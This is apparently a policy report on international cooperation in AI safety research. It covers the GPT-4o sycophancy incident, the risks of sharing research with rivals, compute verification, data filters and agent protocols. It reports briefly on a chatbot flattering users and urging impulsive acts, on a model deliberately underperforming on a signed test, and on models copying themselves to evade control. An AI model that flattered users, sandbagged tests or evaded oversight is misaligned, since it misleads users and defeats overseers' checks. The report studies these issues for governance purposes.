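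Least privilege has broad support. Singapore's IMDA and China's industry ministry both recommend it, OpenAI turns off network access by default for its Codex coding agents, and DeepSeek has built a platform that runs agents in isolated environments. Practices for groups of interacting agents are much less settled.

Human oversight is widely recommended, but Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see many confirmation requests start to accept them without reading. Microsoft's answer is to send people only the uncertain or high-impact decisions. Anthropic's data on its own agents are somewhat reassuring, since experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

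The companion report treats similar recommendations from independent organisations as a sign of convergence, but ten companies can recommend the same measure before anyone has shown how much harm it prevents. The report describes its findings as exploratory. It also leaves out agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goals, a major concern for some of the contributors to the main report.

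### The agenda applied to a flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025, the day before the first Singapore meeting, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong, so the agenda can be checked against a real failure.

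The trouble began with specification, when OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Both editions warn that a model trained on users' approval can learn to pander to them. They ask for better ways to specify what users really want, but nobody has a simple measure of that to replace the thumbs-up.

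The update then passed its tests. Its results on the standard evaluations were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal that had helped distort the training, so training and testing could both miss the same problem.

The 2026 contributors call for fast, broad screening before release to find risks that developers don't know about. Such screening might well have caught the flattery, but OpenAI already knew about that risk. Its staff had discussed it for some time, and its published guidelines discouraged flattery. The release process had no test for it, and a single dedicated test might have been enough.

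OpenAI's trial showed whether people liked the model. The kind of human trial the contributors propose would also measure whether the model was good for them, which would probably take weeks. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a long trial before each one would have slowed its releases considerably. The company promised a smaller step, an optional early testing phase for some updates.

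Monitoring after release worked best. OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The developer of an open-weight model could not have done this.

OpenAI then voluntarily published an account of the failure, including the role of the thumbs-up data, and other developers could use it to check their own training. The contributors want shared systems for reporting incidents, so that such lessons don't depend on one company's willingness to disclose its failures.

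One failure was organisational. OpenAI released the model because users liked it, although some of its expert testers had said that it "felt" slightly off. The agenda also includes research on how a company's procedures and incentives affect safety. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when its metrics look good. Research can help a company design such a procedure, but it can't make the company follow it when a release is due.

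### What the agenda leaves out

The agenda excludes policy, such as rules that would require a company to act on its testers' warnings. The line between research and policy has become harder to draw now that the expanded section on resilience covers reputation systems and contracts for AI agents. The agenda also excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, although both editions use them to illustrate how machines that are safe on their own can fail when they interact.

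Neither edition sets a budget or deadline, or assigns anyone a task. Unlike the Ditchley statement, they set no target for developers' spending on safety. The 2026 contributors write that better tests of dangerous abilities may be critical within several months, but do not say who should produce them.

The agenda also rarely defines success. For example, the contributors want open-weight models that resist malicious retraining, and they report that current unlearning methods withstand several hundred steps of it. They don't say whether withstanding ten thousand steps would be enough.

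## How to judge whether safety research can be shared with a rival

Two governments can agree that a problem needs work and still have good reasons to stop their researchers from working on it together. To help decide when those reasons apply, Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways a joint project could harm a country that takes part, and judge how serious each risk is in four areas of research.

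### Four ways a joint project can backfire

The first risk is that a safety project has capability externalities, meaning that it also makes AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this. A developer starts with a model that has only learned to continue text. People compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. If people prefer a refusal when a user asks how to make a bomb, the model learns to refuse. People also prefer answers that address their question and follow their instructions, so the model learns to give those too. The method makes a model both safer and more useful because it makes the model easier to steer towards whatever people reward.

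Some safety research also makes models more capable. Guest and Williams (2024) report in *Topics for track IIs* that interpretability research done for safety seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts. A country might object to such side effects even if its rival gained no more than it did, because it would rather be the only one to gain.

It is hard to tell in advance which safety research has this effect. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a score for general capability. Results on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. The correlation was strong for truthfulness and alignment, and fairly weak for bias and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). A strong correlation is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure capability externalities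 directly. More capable models may give more truthful answers even if research on truthfulness doesn't make models more capable.

The second risk Bucknall describes is differential advantage, in which the project helps one rival more than the other. Suppose a developer that is a year ahead explains how it prepares its safety training data. The leader learns nothing new, while the other developer saves months of trial and error. Both companies' models become safer, but the leader loses some of its lead. The rival can also gain from access to people and computers during the project, whatever the research finds.

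Joint work can also leak sensitive information about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's power grid, researchers need to know how the grid works and where it is weak. A country that wanted a rival's help with the estimate would have to show the rival those weaknesses.

Finally, a partner may use the project to do harm. Someone who helps write shared software can hide a backdoor in it, a secret way to get in or change what the software does. If the software checks whether countries are keeping an agreement, a backdoor could let one of them break the agreement undetected. A partner could also use computing time meant for safety experiments to develop a dangerous system.

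### How four areas of research compare

Bucknall and colleagues chose four areas in which cooperation had already started or had prominent supporters. Their method was qualitative. They reasoned through how each kind of harm could come about in each area, without surveying experts or defining where "minimal" risk ends and "moderate" risk begins. They reached these ratings:

| Area | Capability externality | Differential advantage | Leaks | Opportunity for harm |
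|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms (ways to check claims about AI systems or computing resources) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (shared procedures and best practices) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (such as shared computers and research software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
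| Evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do and how safe they are) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but not that they should avoid the harder areas.

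The order is plausible, but the differences are small, and nothing in the table rates above "moderate". The ratings also depend on the project one imagines. Protocols get a "minimal" rating for leaks partly because participants could avoid topics that involve national security secrets. Participants in a joint evaluation could do the same by testing models for bias instead of hacking ability. Bucknall and colleagues point this out, but still rate evaluations as "moderate" because some involve secrets. Two projects in the same area can therefore differ more in risk than the areas do.

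The ratings also come from one side of the rivalry, since none of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. A Chinese official might well consider hardware verification riskier than they do, because checking how much computing power a Chinese company has would also show Washington how well its restrictions on advanced chips are working.

### Other ways to draw the line

*The Singapore Consensus* uses a simpler test, which changed between editions. The 2025 edition defines areas of mutual interest as research and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. The 2026 edition defines them as research and information that developers can collaborate on with minimal downside risk. A harmless project with no benefit can therefore pass the new test but not the old one.

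Both editions give certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as examples, citing Bucknall's paper. The paper puts evaluations among the harder areas, so it matters a lot which ones "certain" covers. The comparison with Boeing and Airbus is mainly about differential advantage and has little bearing on leaks or sabotage, so it doesn't settle which evaluations qualify.

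The 2025 edition also argues that no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur. This is too strong, because an embarrassing failure at one company can send its customers to another. The claim is more convincing for disasters that cross borders or turn the public against AI in general. Companies and states can also have different interests, since a developer may profit from publishing something that its government would prefer to keep from a rival.

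Guest and Williams look at a more modest kind of cooperation, unofficial dialogues between experts, known to diplomats as "track II". They want participants to avoid proliferation (spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use abilities) and to avoid unintentionally revealing how capable a country's systems are. Bucknall's four risks do not cover the second concern very well, because the leaks they describe mostly involve other technologies.

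A participant can reveal a lot by accident. If someone mentions that a company has started testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, others may infer that the models are close to having it. They may be wrong, but a government could still act on the inference. Accurate information can also cause trouble. A rival that learns about a weakness can target it, and one that is less uncertain about a country's military AI may act more aggressively.

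Guest and Williams mostly advise keeping to published information and avoiding technical detail about unreleased systems. That leaves plenty to discuss, including how to organise independent audits and which red lines developers should not cross. They also suggest some technical topics that are unlikely to make AI much more useful, such as detecting anomalous behaviour and keeping AI systems safe when they interact. Safe interaction is a particularly good candidate because failures can arise between systems that belong to different countries, and neither country can fix those alone. But Guest and Williams acknowledge that some discussions would be more productive if participants could talk about what they had seen in unreleased systems.

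Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, start from the benefits of safety research. A public good is something that everyone can use and that one person's use does not diminish, such as a stable climate. If a developer finds a way to prevent a certain kind of accident, people everywhere become safer, but the developer pays for the research. Each company or country is therefore tempted to wait for others to do the work, and too little gets done. Rivals thus have a reason to share the costs as well as the results.

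Blomquist and colleagues also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures often need or produce advanced capabilities. They try to separate the two kinds of work:

- **Separable from capabilities**: tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response procedures, and shutdown mechanisms.
- **Closely tied to capabilities**: technical alignment research, improvements in reliability, and methods for overseeing AI systems that may also advance their general abilities.

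But both of their lists include evaluation frameworks, split by whether the framework requires sophisticated AI reasoning. One passage uses interpretability as an example of the paradox, and another uses it as an example of work that researchers can credibly separate from capabilities. As with Bucknall's ratings, a whole field seems too large a unit to judge. Where a project mixes safety and capabilities work, Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could pass on the safety principle and hold back the sensitive details.

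These approaches agree on a good deal, but some of the same people worked on them. Robert Trager, Ben Harack and Scott Singer co-wrote both Bucknall's paper and Blomquist's, and two of Blomquist's co-authors, Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, helped produce the 2026 Singapore text. Their agreement therefore supports the criteria less strongly than agreement between separate groups would.

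### Two proposals

Suppose American and Chinese researchers want to develop a way to confirm how much computing power a developer used to train a model, so that each country can check whether the other is keeping to an agreed limit. Sharing this work is unlikely to advance AI capabilities, because measuring a training run does not improve the model. It would also give neither side much advantage over the other if both agree in advance what the method will measure, as the parties to the Open Skies Treaty did with their sensors.

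Leaks are a bigger problem. Inspectors who enter a data centre to count chips may also see how its operators protect it, and building a check into the hardware may require detailed knowledge of each side's chips. A backdoor could also make a large training run look small. The researchers could reduce the risk of leaks by choosing a method that works regardless of the chip's design. To guard against backdoors, they could publish their code and pay outsiders to find flaws in it. With these precautions the project looks acceptable, though using the method inside a working data centre would need a separate decision.

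Now suppose the same researchers want to test how well each other's models can attack computer networks. Testing a model doesn't itself improve it, although a difficult benchmark can become a target for developers. Differential advantage is more worrying. A serious test requires elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance, and the same techniques can make the model better at hacking outside the test. For example, researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now include this in a model's standing instructions. If one country has better elicitation techniques, the other gains more from seeing them. A good test also lets a country that wants a hacking tool measure its progress.

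The other risks are serious too. Realistic tests might reveal how a country's networks work by imitating them. Each side would also get access to the other's models and testing systems, and could try to tamper with them. A security official would have good reason to reject this proposal.

But the researchers could narrow the joint evaluation. Each country could test its own models at home and keep its elicitation techniques private. The shared tasks could use old software flaws that are already public, instead of copies of real networks. The two sides would then mainly agree on how to run and report a test, such as how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and what counts as success. This is closer to a protocol than to a joint evaluation, and all four risks become small. The countries would still have to decide whether to exchange scores, which would give each side some information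 about how capable the other's models are.

Guest and Williams suggest narrowing the subject instead. They distinguish offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from abilities that would help an AI system evade human control, such as copying itself to an outside server. The second kind seems harder for a country to use against a rival, so methods for testing it are safer to share. The distinction is imperfect, because methods for testing whether a model can act on its own may also help someone build better agents for other purposes.

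In both cases the topic is still evaluation, but the verdict changes because of what the researchers would exchange. Ding makes a similar point in *Keep your enemies safer* about American transfers of nuclear safety technology, which depended on the features of the technology and the process of sharing it as well as on motives. But the countries also learn less from a narrower exchange. If they test their models separately and keep the scores to themselves, neither learns how dangerous the other's models are or whether the other side tested them properly.

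### What the four risks leave out

Bucknall and colleagues leave the specific benefits of cooperation to later research, so their criteria favour projects that do very little. For example, a shared glossary would rate very low on all four risks even if nobody used it.

This choice is defensible because the benefits of research are hard to predict, and an official who has to approve a project needs to know what could go wrong. Researchers can make the case for the benefits separately. This works if someone weighs the two, but an official who sees only a list of risks will usually find it safest to refuse. Refusing also has risks. Guest and Williams note that if a rival seems likely enough to cause an AI accident, and unlikely enough to use AI offensively, sharing even methods for testing offensive abilities might be good for national security.

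The proposal to check computing power shows how much the benefits can matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms that can either race at speed 1 or keep to a safer speed, *g*. If one firm secretly starts racing and the other notices only after a delay of *L*, the cheater gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). If the safer speed is half of full speed and detection takes six months, the lead is worth three months of progress at full speed. Research that cut the delay to two months would reduce the lead to one month and make cheating less tempting. But better detection does not guarantee restraint, because in the model both firms racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay, meaning that neither gains by slowing down alone.

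Helping a rival can even be the purpose of sharing research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Bucknall's criteria would count some of what the leader shares as a differential advantage for the rival, but in this deal that advantage gives the rival a reason to hold back. When the rewards for leading are high, however, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is the right size.

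*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, discusses the possibility that investing in safety increases risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. Shared methods can also harm people in the rival country. A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons may be easy to adapt to block political speech, and China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The four risks don't cover this harm because they concern only harm to the country that shares the method or gains for its rival. Guest and Williams advise asking what a rival would count as misuse before sharing ways to prevent it.

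Differential advantage also depends on who is ahead. If American testers have better elicitation techniques, an exchange helps China more, so the two governments could honestly apply the same criteria and reach opposite conclusions. The leader may also vary by subject or be unknown. Each side could judge every project for itself, with projects going ahead only where both agree. This is workable, but it will exclude some projects that would make both countries safer.

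The evidence is also mixed on how a country that is behind will behave. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a formal model to show that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. That is a reason not to help it catch up. But in the simulated race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind made people more likely to choose unsafe development. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices after controlling for their position and the history of the game. A formal model and a game with individual players are both weak evidence about governments, but both findings are compatible with offering a country that is behind safety methods that do little to help it catch up. Under that policy, capability externalities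 would be the most important of the four risks to judge correctly.

Finally, a judgement can go out of date. Microsoft opened a research institute in China in 1998, when few people thought of AI as a strategic technology. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced deep learning. A government would probably examine a similar project much more carefully today. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that precautions can become inadequate as a field becomes more sensitive, and give early nuclear research as another example.

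Researchers can deal with part of this problem by sharing work in stages and reviewing the risks before each stage. This lets them stop the next exchange, though they cannot take back what a rival has already learned. That is a good reason to be stricter about sharing methods, which remain useful to a rival for years, than about sharing an agreed definition or a reporting form.

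## Research judged suitable for open cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification mechanisms and shared protocols as carrying the lowest risks. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus lists some narrower areas of mutual interest, including filters for training data, the safety of open-weight models, and common protocols for AI agents. Research that is safe to share can still be years from use, and some of these items are much further along than others.

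### Verifying claims about AI systems

Suppose two governments agree that no developer will release a very large model until it has passed certain tests. Each will want to know whether the other is complying, but neither will hand over its models to prove it. Verification research looks for ways to check a claim without exposing the secrets behind it. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board that lists what outsiders might check: how a developer trained a system, what the system can do, and whether the developer tested it properly.

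Rivals have an unusual reason to research verification mechanisms together. If American engineers design a mechanism alone, Chinese officials have little reason to trust its results, however good it is, and it may not work with Chinese equipment. The research could also be useful without a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that many of the same mechanisms could help a government enforce its domestic rules.

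Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the problem into four checks:

- **Accuracy**: the developer trained or ran its models in the way it declared.
- **Compliance**: the declared models, data and code follow the rules.
- **No hidden work**: known data centres are not doing large jobs that nobody declared.
- **No hidden data centres**: nobody has secretly gathered enough AI chips for a large job.

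Someone who wants to cheat will choose the check that is easiest to beat, so three strong checks don't help much if the fourth is weak. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Manufacturers often cannot repair flaws in finished chips |
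| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations to inspectors in confidence | Staff may be few or loyal |
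| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the other side's help | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need little new technology, so governments could start using them soon. These methods rely on large AI projects involving many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. The methods will become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work, and would also be less effective if a state limited a secret project to a few people it trusts.

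### What trusted hardware can show

Some AI chips can already produce evidence of part of what they do. A feature called secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software. That software can record which program the chip runs and on what data, and sign the record with a secret key inside the chip. An outsider can check this signed record, called an attestation.

Confidential computing lets an inspector test a model while keeping both the model and the tests private. The developer encrypts its model, the inspector encrypts a set of tests, and both send them to a program that each side has read in advance. The hardware decrypts both only inside that program and signs the result. If the program can output only "pass" or "fail", the inspector learns very little about the model. The developer never sees the test questions, so it can't prepare the model for them.

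Rivals could use signed attestations to run audits whose results both sides can check. The UK's AI safety institute has piloted confidential evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But an attestation shows only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. If the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, the signed result would be genuine but misleading. A secret test could also have a hidden purpose, such as extracting information about the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for open work on ways to show that a secret test does what its owner claims.

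The British pilot was presumably an easy case, because nobody was trying to cheat. A state that wanted to break an agreement would control the building, could open up the chips and could hire excellent engineers. Current security features probably would not withstand such an attack. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and a competitor's confidential computing and related technologies in 2024. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that four million Nvidia H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

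Separate devices look more promising in the short term. A device that only records network traffic or power use can be fairly simple, and engineers can add it to an existing data centre. Both countries can inspect the design and take random samples apart. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, which seems optimistic for a large system. Baker and colleagues think precise measurements may require a device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices.

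Harack and colleagues also propose a data centre that rival states would build and guard together. A developer's own data centre would first produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from its data and code. The strings don't reveal the data, but they stop matching if anyone changes it. Later the developer would load the data into the shared data centre, where a program would check it against the commitments, run the agreed tests and show inspectors only the results.

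Checking what a model learned from is harder, because a finished model does not contain a list of its training texts. In one method, the developer saves copies of the model at regular points during training, along with the data and code used between them. An inspector picks some of the intervals between copies at random, repeats that training on trusted computers and checks whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy. If the records for a tenth of the intervals are false, and repeating the training reliably exposes a false record, 30 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. But a dishonest developer may be able to fake copies that pass, and researchers are still working on tests to catch this.

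### Backdoors in the mechanism

Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws. This is a good defence against backdoors in software because the other side's experts can find a flaw that one side planted. Publication also helps a future cheat look for accidental flaws, but a rival government would probably look hard for them anyway.

The size of the reward matters, though. Companies that pay for such discoveries rarely offer more than $100,000, even for the most serious hardware flaws. A government that planned to break an AI treaty might pay much more for the same discovery and keep it secret.

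Hardware is harder to check than software, since a published design does not prove that the factory followed it. Any technique for inspecting the full structure of the most advanced chips would destroy them. This also favors separate devices, which can use older and simpler chips that the two sides test or even manufacture together.

None of these verification methods is ready to support a treaty on AI training. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expected detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to verify even then. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. According to the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, engineers still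 have to make hardware-enabled mechanisms efficient and build them into data centres.

### Checking a claim about computing power

A calculation shows what an inspector would have to find out. Suppose a country declares that one of its developers trained a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days, and that the training stayed below an agreed limit of 10²⁶ operations. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. The developer reports a utilisation of 40%, meaning that the chips did 40% of the operations they could have done. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

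20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about 31% below the limit. An inspector would need to check every input, and some are much easier to check than others:

- **Number of chips**: inspectors can count them and compare the count with sales records. With the other inputs unchanged, about 29,000 chips would reach the limit.
- **Speed of each chip**: this depends on the type of chip and on how precisely it stores numbers. Many AI chips run about twice as fast with less precise numbers, which could raise the total to 1.4 × 10²⁶.
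- **Length of the training**: 145 days would reach the limit. Power records could help to confirm when the work started and stopped.
- **Utilisation**: this is the hardest input to check from outside. A utilisation of 58% would reach the limit, which is high for a large training run but not impossible.
- **Anything left out**: the developer might have done part of the training in another data centre, or started from a model that it had already trained.

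After counting the chips and confirming the dates, the inspector would still have to estimate how heavily the chips were used, for example from the power they drew. At full utilisation, the same chips could do 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If they drew more power than the declared training needed, or the training seemed unnecessarily slow, they might also have been used for something else.

A rough estimate would be enough here. The true total would have to be 45% above the declared one to exceed the limit, so a measurement accurate to within 20% could confirm the claim. If the developer had declared 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the same measurement would not settle whether the true total was within the limit. Negotiators could avoid many such disputes by requiring extra checks for any declared total close to the limit.

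The developer could support this estimate without revealing its training data, code or model, though sensors might reveal something about how efficiently it works. To confirm that the chips did the declared training, an inspector would also need to repeat parts of it on trusted computers, and the developer would want this done with confidential computing or in a shared data centre.

A verified total of operations would not show that the model was safe. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations, so a limit that seems strict when two countries sign it may allow dangerous models a few years later. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are also meant for jobs that occupy thousands of chips for months, so they may miss smaller jobs, such as retraining a finished model for a harmful purpose.

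### Shared protocols

Writing a protocol together carries little risk because the participants mostly organise what they already know. But deciding what the protocol should contain can take a lot of research.

Risk thresholds are a good example. Two countries might agree that a developer must add safeguards before releasing a model that helps people without biology training complete certain laboratory tasks much more often than a web search does. Each country could run the test itself and keep the results private. The difficult part is choosing a test and a level that correspond to real danger, and a simple rule about test scores may not capture what officials want to prevent.

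Companies can also move their own thresholds. According to the 2026 edition, some have recently revised their safety frameworks after crossing earlier thresholds or when regulations took effect. An international agreement would make it harder to move thresholds, but also harder to correct wrong ones.

A safety framework is a document in which a company says which dangers it tests for, what its thresholds are and what it will do if a model crosses one. In Seoul in 2024, many developers committed to publishing one. Several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments from CAICT, the research academy under China's industry ministry. Researchers on both sides therefore have public texts to compare. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments could set criteria for assessing the frameworks. Without shared criteria, two companies can both promise to stop at an "unacceptable"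 level of risk and mean different things by it.

Incident reports are also hard to combine if countries count different events. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, had not crashed or been hacked, and most of the people it flattered probably came to no serious harm. A definition that required a documented injury might exclude it, while one that covered every bad answer would make it hard to find among millions of trivial cases. Researchers therefore have to agree on how serious an event must be, whether near misses count, what a report should contain and who should receive it. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep private. With a common definition, each country could collect confidential reports at home and share only the totals.

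Countries could also agree on a standard for protecting model weights, the parameters a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights of a closed model can run it without the developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards. The standard could specify how developers should encrypt weights and how an inspector could confirm that the protection works without seeing the weights. Researchers have studied related uses of zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical methods for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Countries have already worked together on cryptographic standards through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) while keeping their own implementations private.

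Each government would like its rival's model weights to be safe from terrorists, but may want its own spies to have access to them. Better weight protection also does little against distillation, because the imitator needs only the model's answers.

A more general objection is that states shape standards to their own advantage. World Trade Organization rules require members to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to stop them favouring their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues write that Chinese actors promoted standards that suited them at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, then used the trade rules to justify enforcing these standards on foreign companies in China. They consider such misuse an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well, though they note that states and companies in general use these bodies to advance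 their own interests.

The objection is strongest where a standard decides whose products may be sold. A common incident form gives no country much advantage, but requiring a particular security feature in AI chips could favour the country whose companies already make it. Negotiators can reduce this problem by specifying the result, such as a level of protection, and letting each country choose how to reach it.

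### Filters for training data

Filters that remove weapons and abuse material from training data are probably the easiest to share of the items that the 2026 edition marks as mutual interests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) presents one for text related to biological threats. The filter searches each training document for key terms that a language model extracted from about 24,000 biology papers, and keeps the document if it finds fewer than two. More than 91% of documents pass this quick test. A small AI model then checks the others to separate worrying content from ordinary biology. Running this model takes less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

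The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered text. They attacked them by training them further on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, which is the basis for the tenfold advantage, mentioned earlier, over safeguards added after training. Retraining on harmless text from Wikipedia did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

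The result is impressive, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would probably cost about a hundred dollars to rent. A determined group could afford much more retraining, and the experiments don't show how much would eventually work. The models were also small, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. This weakness matters less if the information is easy to find, since an attacker who already has it may gain little from the model.

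The 2026 edition argues that no developer benefits from having weapons or abuse material in its training data. This is true of abuse material, but the boundary is less clear in biology. The strictest version of the filter used the list of terms alone and removed every document it flagged, about 8% of the total. Some of that text would probably be useful to vaccine developers. A company with a closed model could give trusted customers separate access to it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot control who gets such access.

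O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models, so developers anywhere can build on them. Sharing the examples used to build a filter requires more care, because a collection of texts to remove could also help someone who wants to misuse them. Researchers have to apply for access to the papers that supplied the filter's terms. Sharing abuse images is illegal in most countries, so companies usually exchange digital fingerprints of known images instead.

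Researchers in each country could improve these filters by contributing terms and examples that the others lack, since an English list of terms does not catch Chinese text. They could also publish how well their filters work. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, several leading developers had said that they filtered their data, but none had explained in detail what they removed or how they measured success.

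It would be hard to confirm that a rival had used the filter. Baker and colleagues think that inspectors might verify a rule covering 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it. A developer could keep all of the 8% that the strict filter removes and still pass a 90% check. Sharing the filter is still worthwhile, because using it makes a developer's own model harder to misuse, whatever its rival does.

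### Open-weight models

Data filtering matters especially for open-weight models because, according to the 2026 edition, it is the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release. The edition describes managing the risks of these models as a mutual interest, since the models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

Countries could share a method for testing a model before its release, in which the developer retrains a copy for harmful purposes and sees how dangerous it becomes. Few developers run this test, and researchers don't know how to estimate reliably what a skilled attacker could achieve. Two countries could agree on how much data and computing power the test should use, and report their results in the same form. They would not need to exchange the harmful training data.

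States could also work together on ways to trace a model's origin. A developer can put a statistical mark in a model's parameters, or train the model to give an identifying answer to a secret phrase. Researchers can also compare unmarked models to work out which descended from which. If police find a model that produces abuse images and can trace it to a particular published model, the developer of the published model can learn which safeguard failed. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin may be able to remove the mark, and researchers are still studying how well marks survive retraining.

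Chinese developers rely more on open models than American developers do, so strict requirements for managing these risks would burden them more, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect a commercial motive. They might accept a common test more easily than a rule about which models developers may publish. Keeping a model closed also has drawbacks, since it can concentrate power and make independent research harder.

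### Common protocols for AI agents

An AI agent that books a trip has to deal with websites, payment services and other companies' agents, some of them in other countries, so these systems need common ways to communicate. The Model Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to connect to tools and data, Agent2Agent lets agents from different developers pass tasks to one another, and the Agent Payments Protocol covers purchases. The 2026 edition counts standardising such protocols as a mutual interest because they work well only if most of the industry adopts them.

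Companies can use a common protocol without revealing much. A hotel taking an online booking needs to know whom an agent represents and whether the customer approved the price, but not which model the agent uses, what instructions it received or what else it has stored about the customer.

Standards for detecting and repairing damage are less developed than those for identifying agents, because most monitoring still happens inside individual systems. If one company's agent misreads a date and another company's agent then cancels a flight, each company may have records of only its own part. Researchers are starting to develop common formats for these records, which would let investigators reconstruct the whole sequence.

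Common protocols also create risks. A flaw in a widely used protocol could affect agents everywhere at once, and a system that identifies every agent could help a government monitor the people who use them. Malicious developers can ignore the protocols. The concern that states and companies could shape standards to their own advantage applies here too, since all three protocols began at American companies.

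Companies have a commercial reason to adopt agent protocols, because an agent that cannot deal with foreign businesses is less useful. The protocols may therefore spread without any agreement between governments. But companies have less reason to adopt features that mainly help outsiders investigate mistakes, such as shared records, so public research money would probably add the most there.

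## Research held back or shared only in part

Governments and developers usually withhold research on how well their models can attack targets such as a power grid, though they can sometimes share part of it. Companies can agree on how AI booking agents should communicate without revealing much, but they would have to reveal far more to compare their models' attack capabilities.

### Which tests are sensitive

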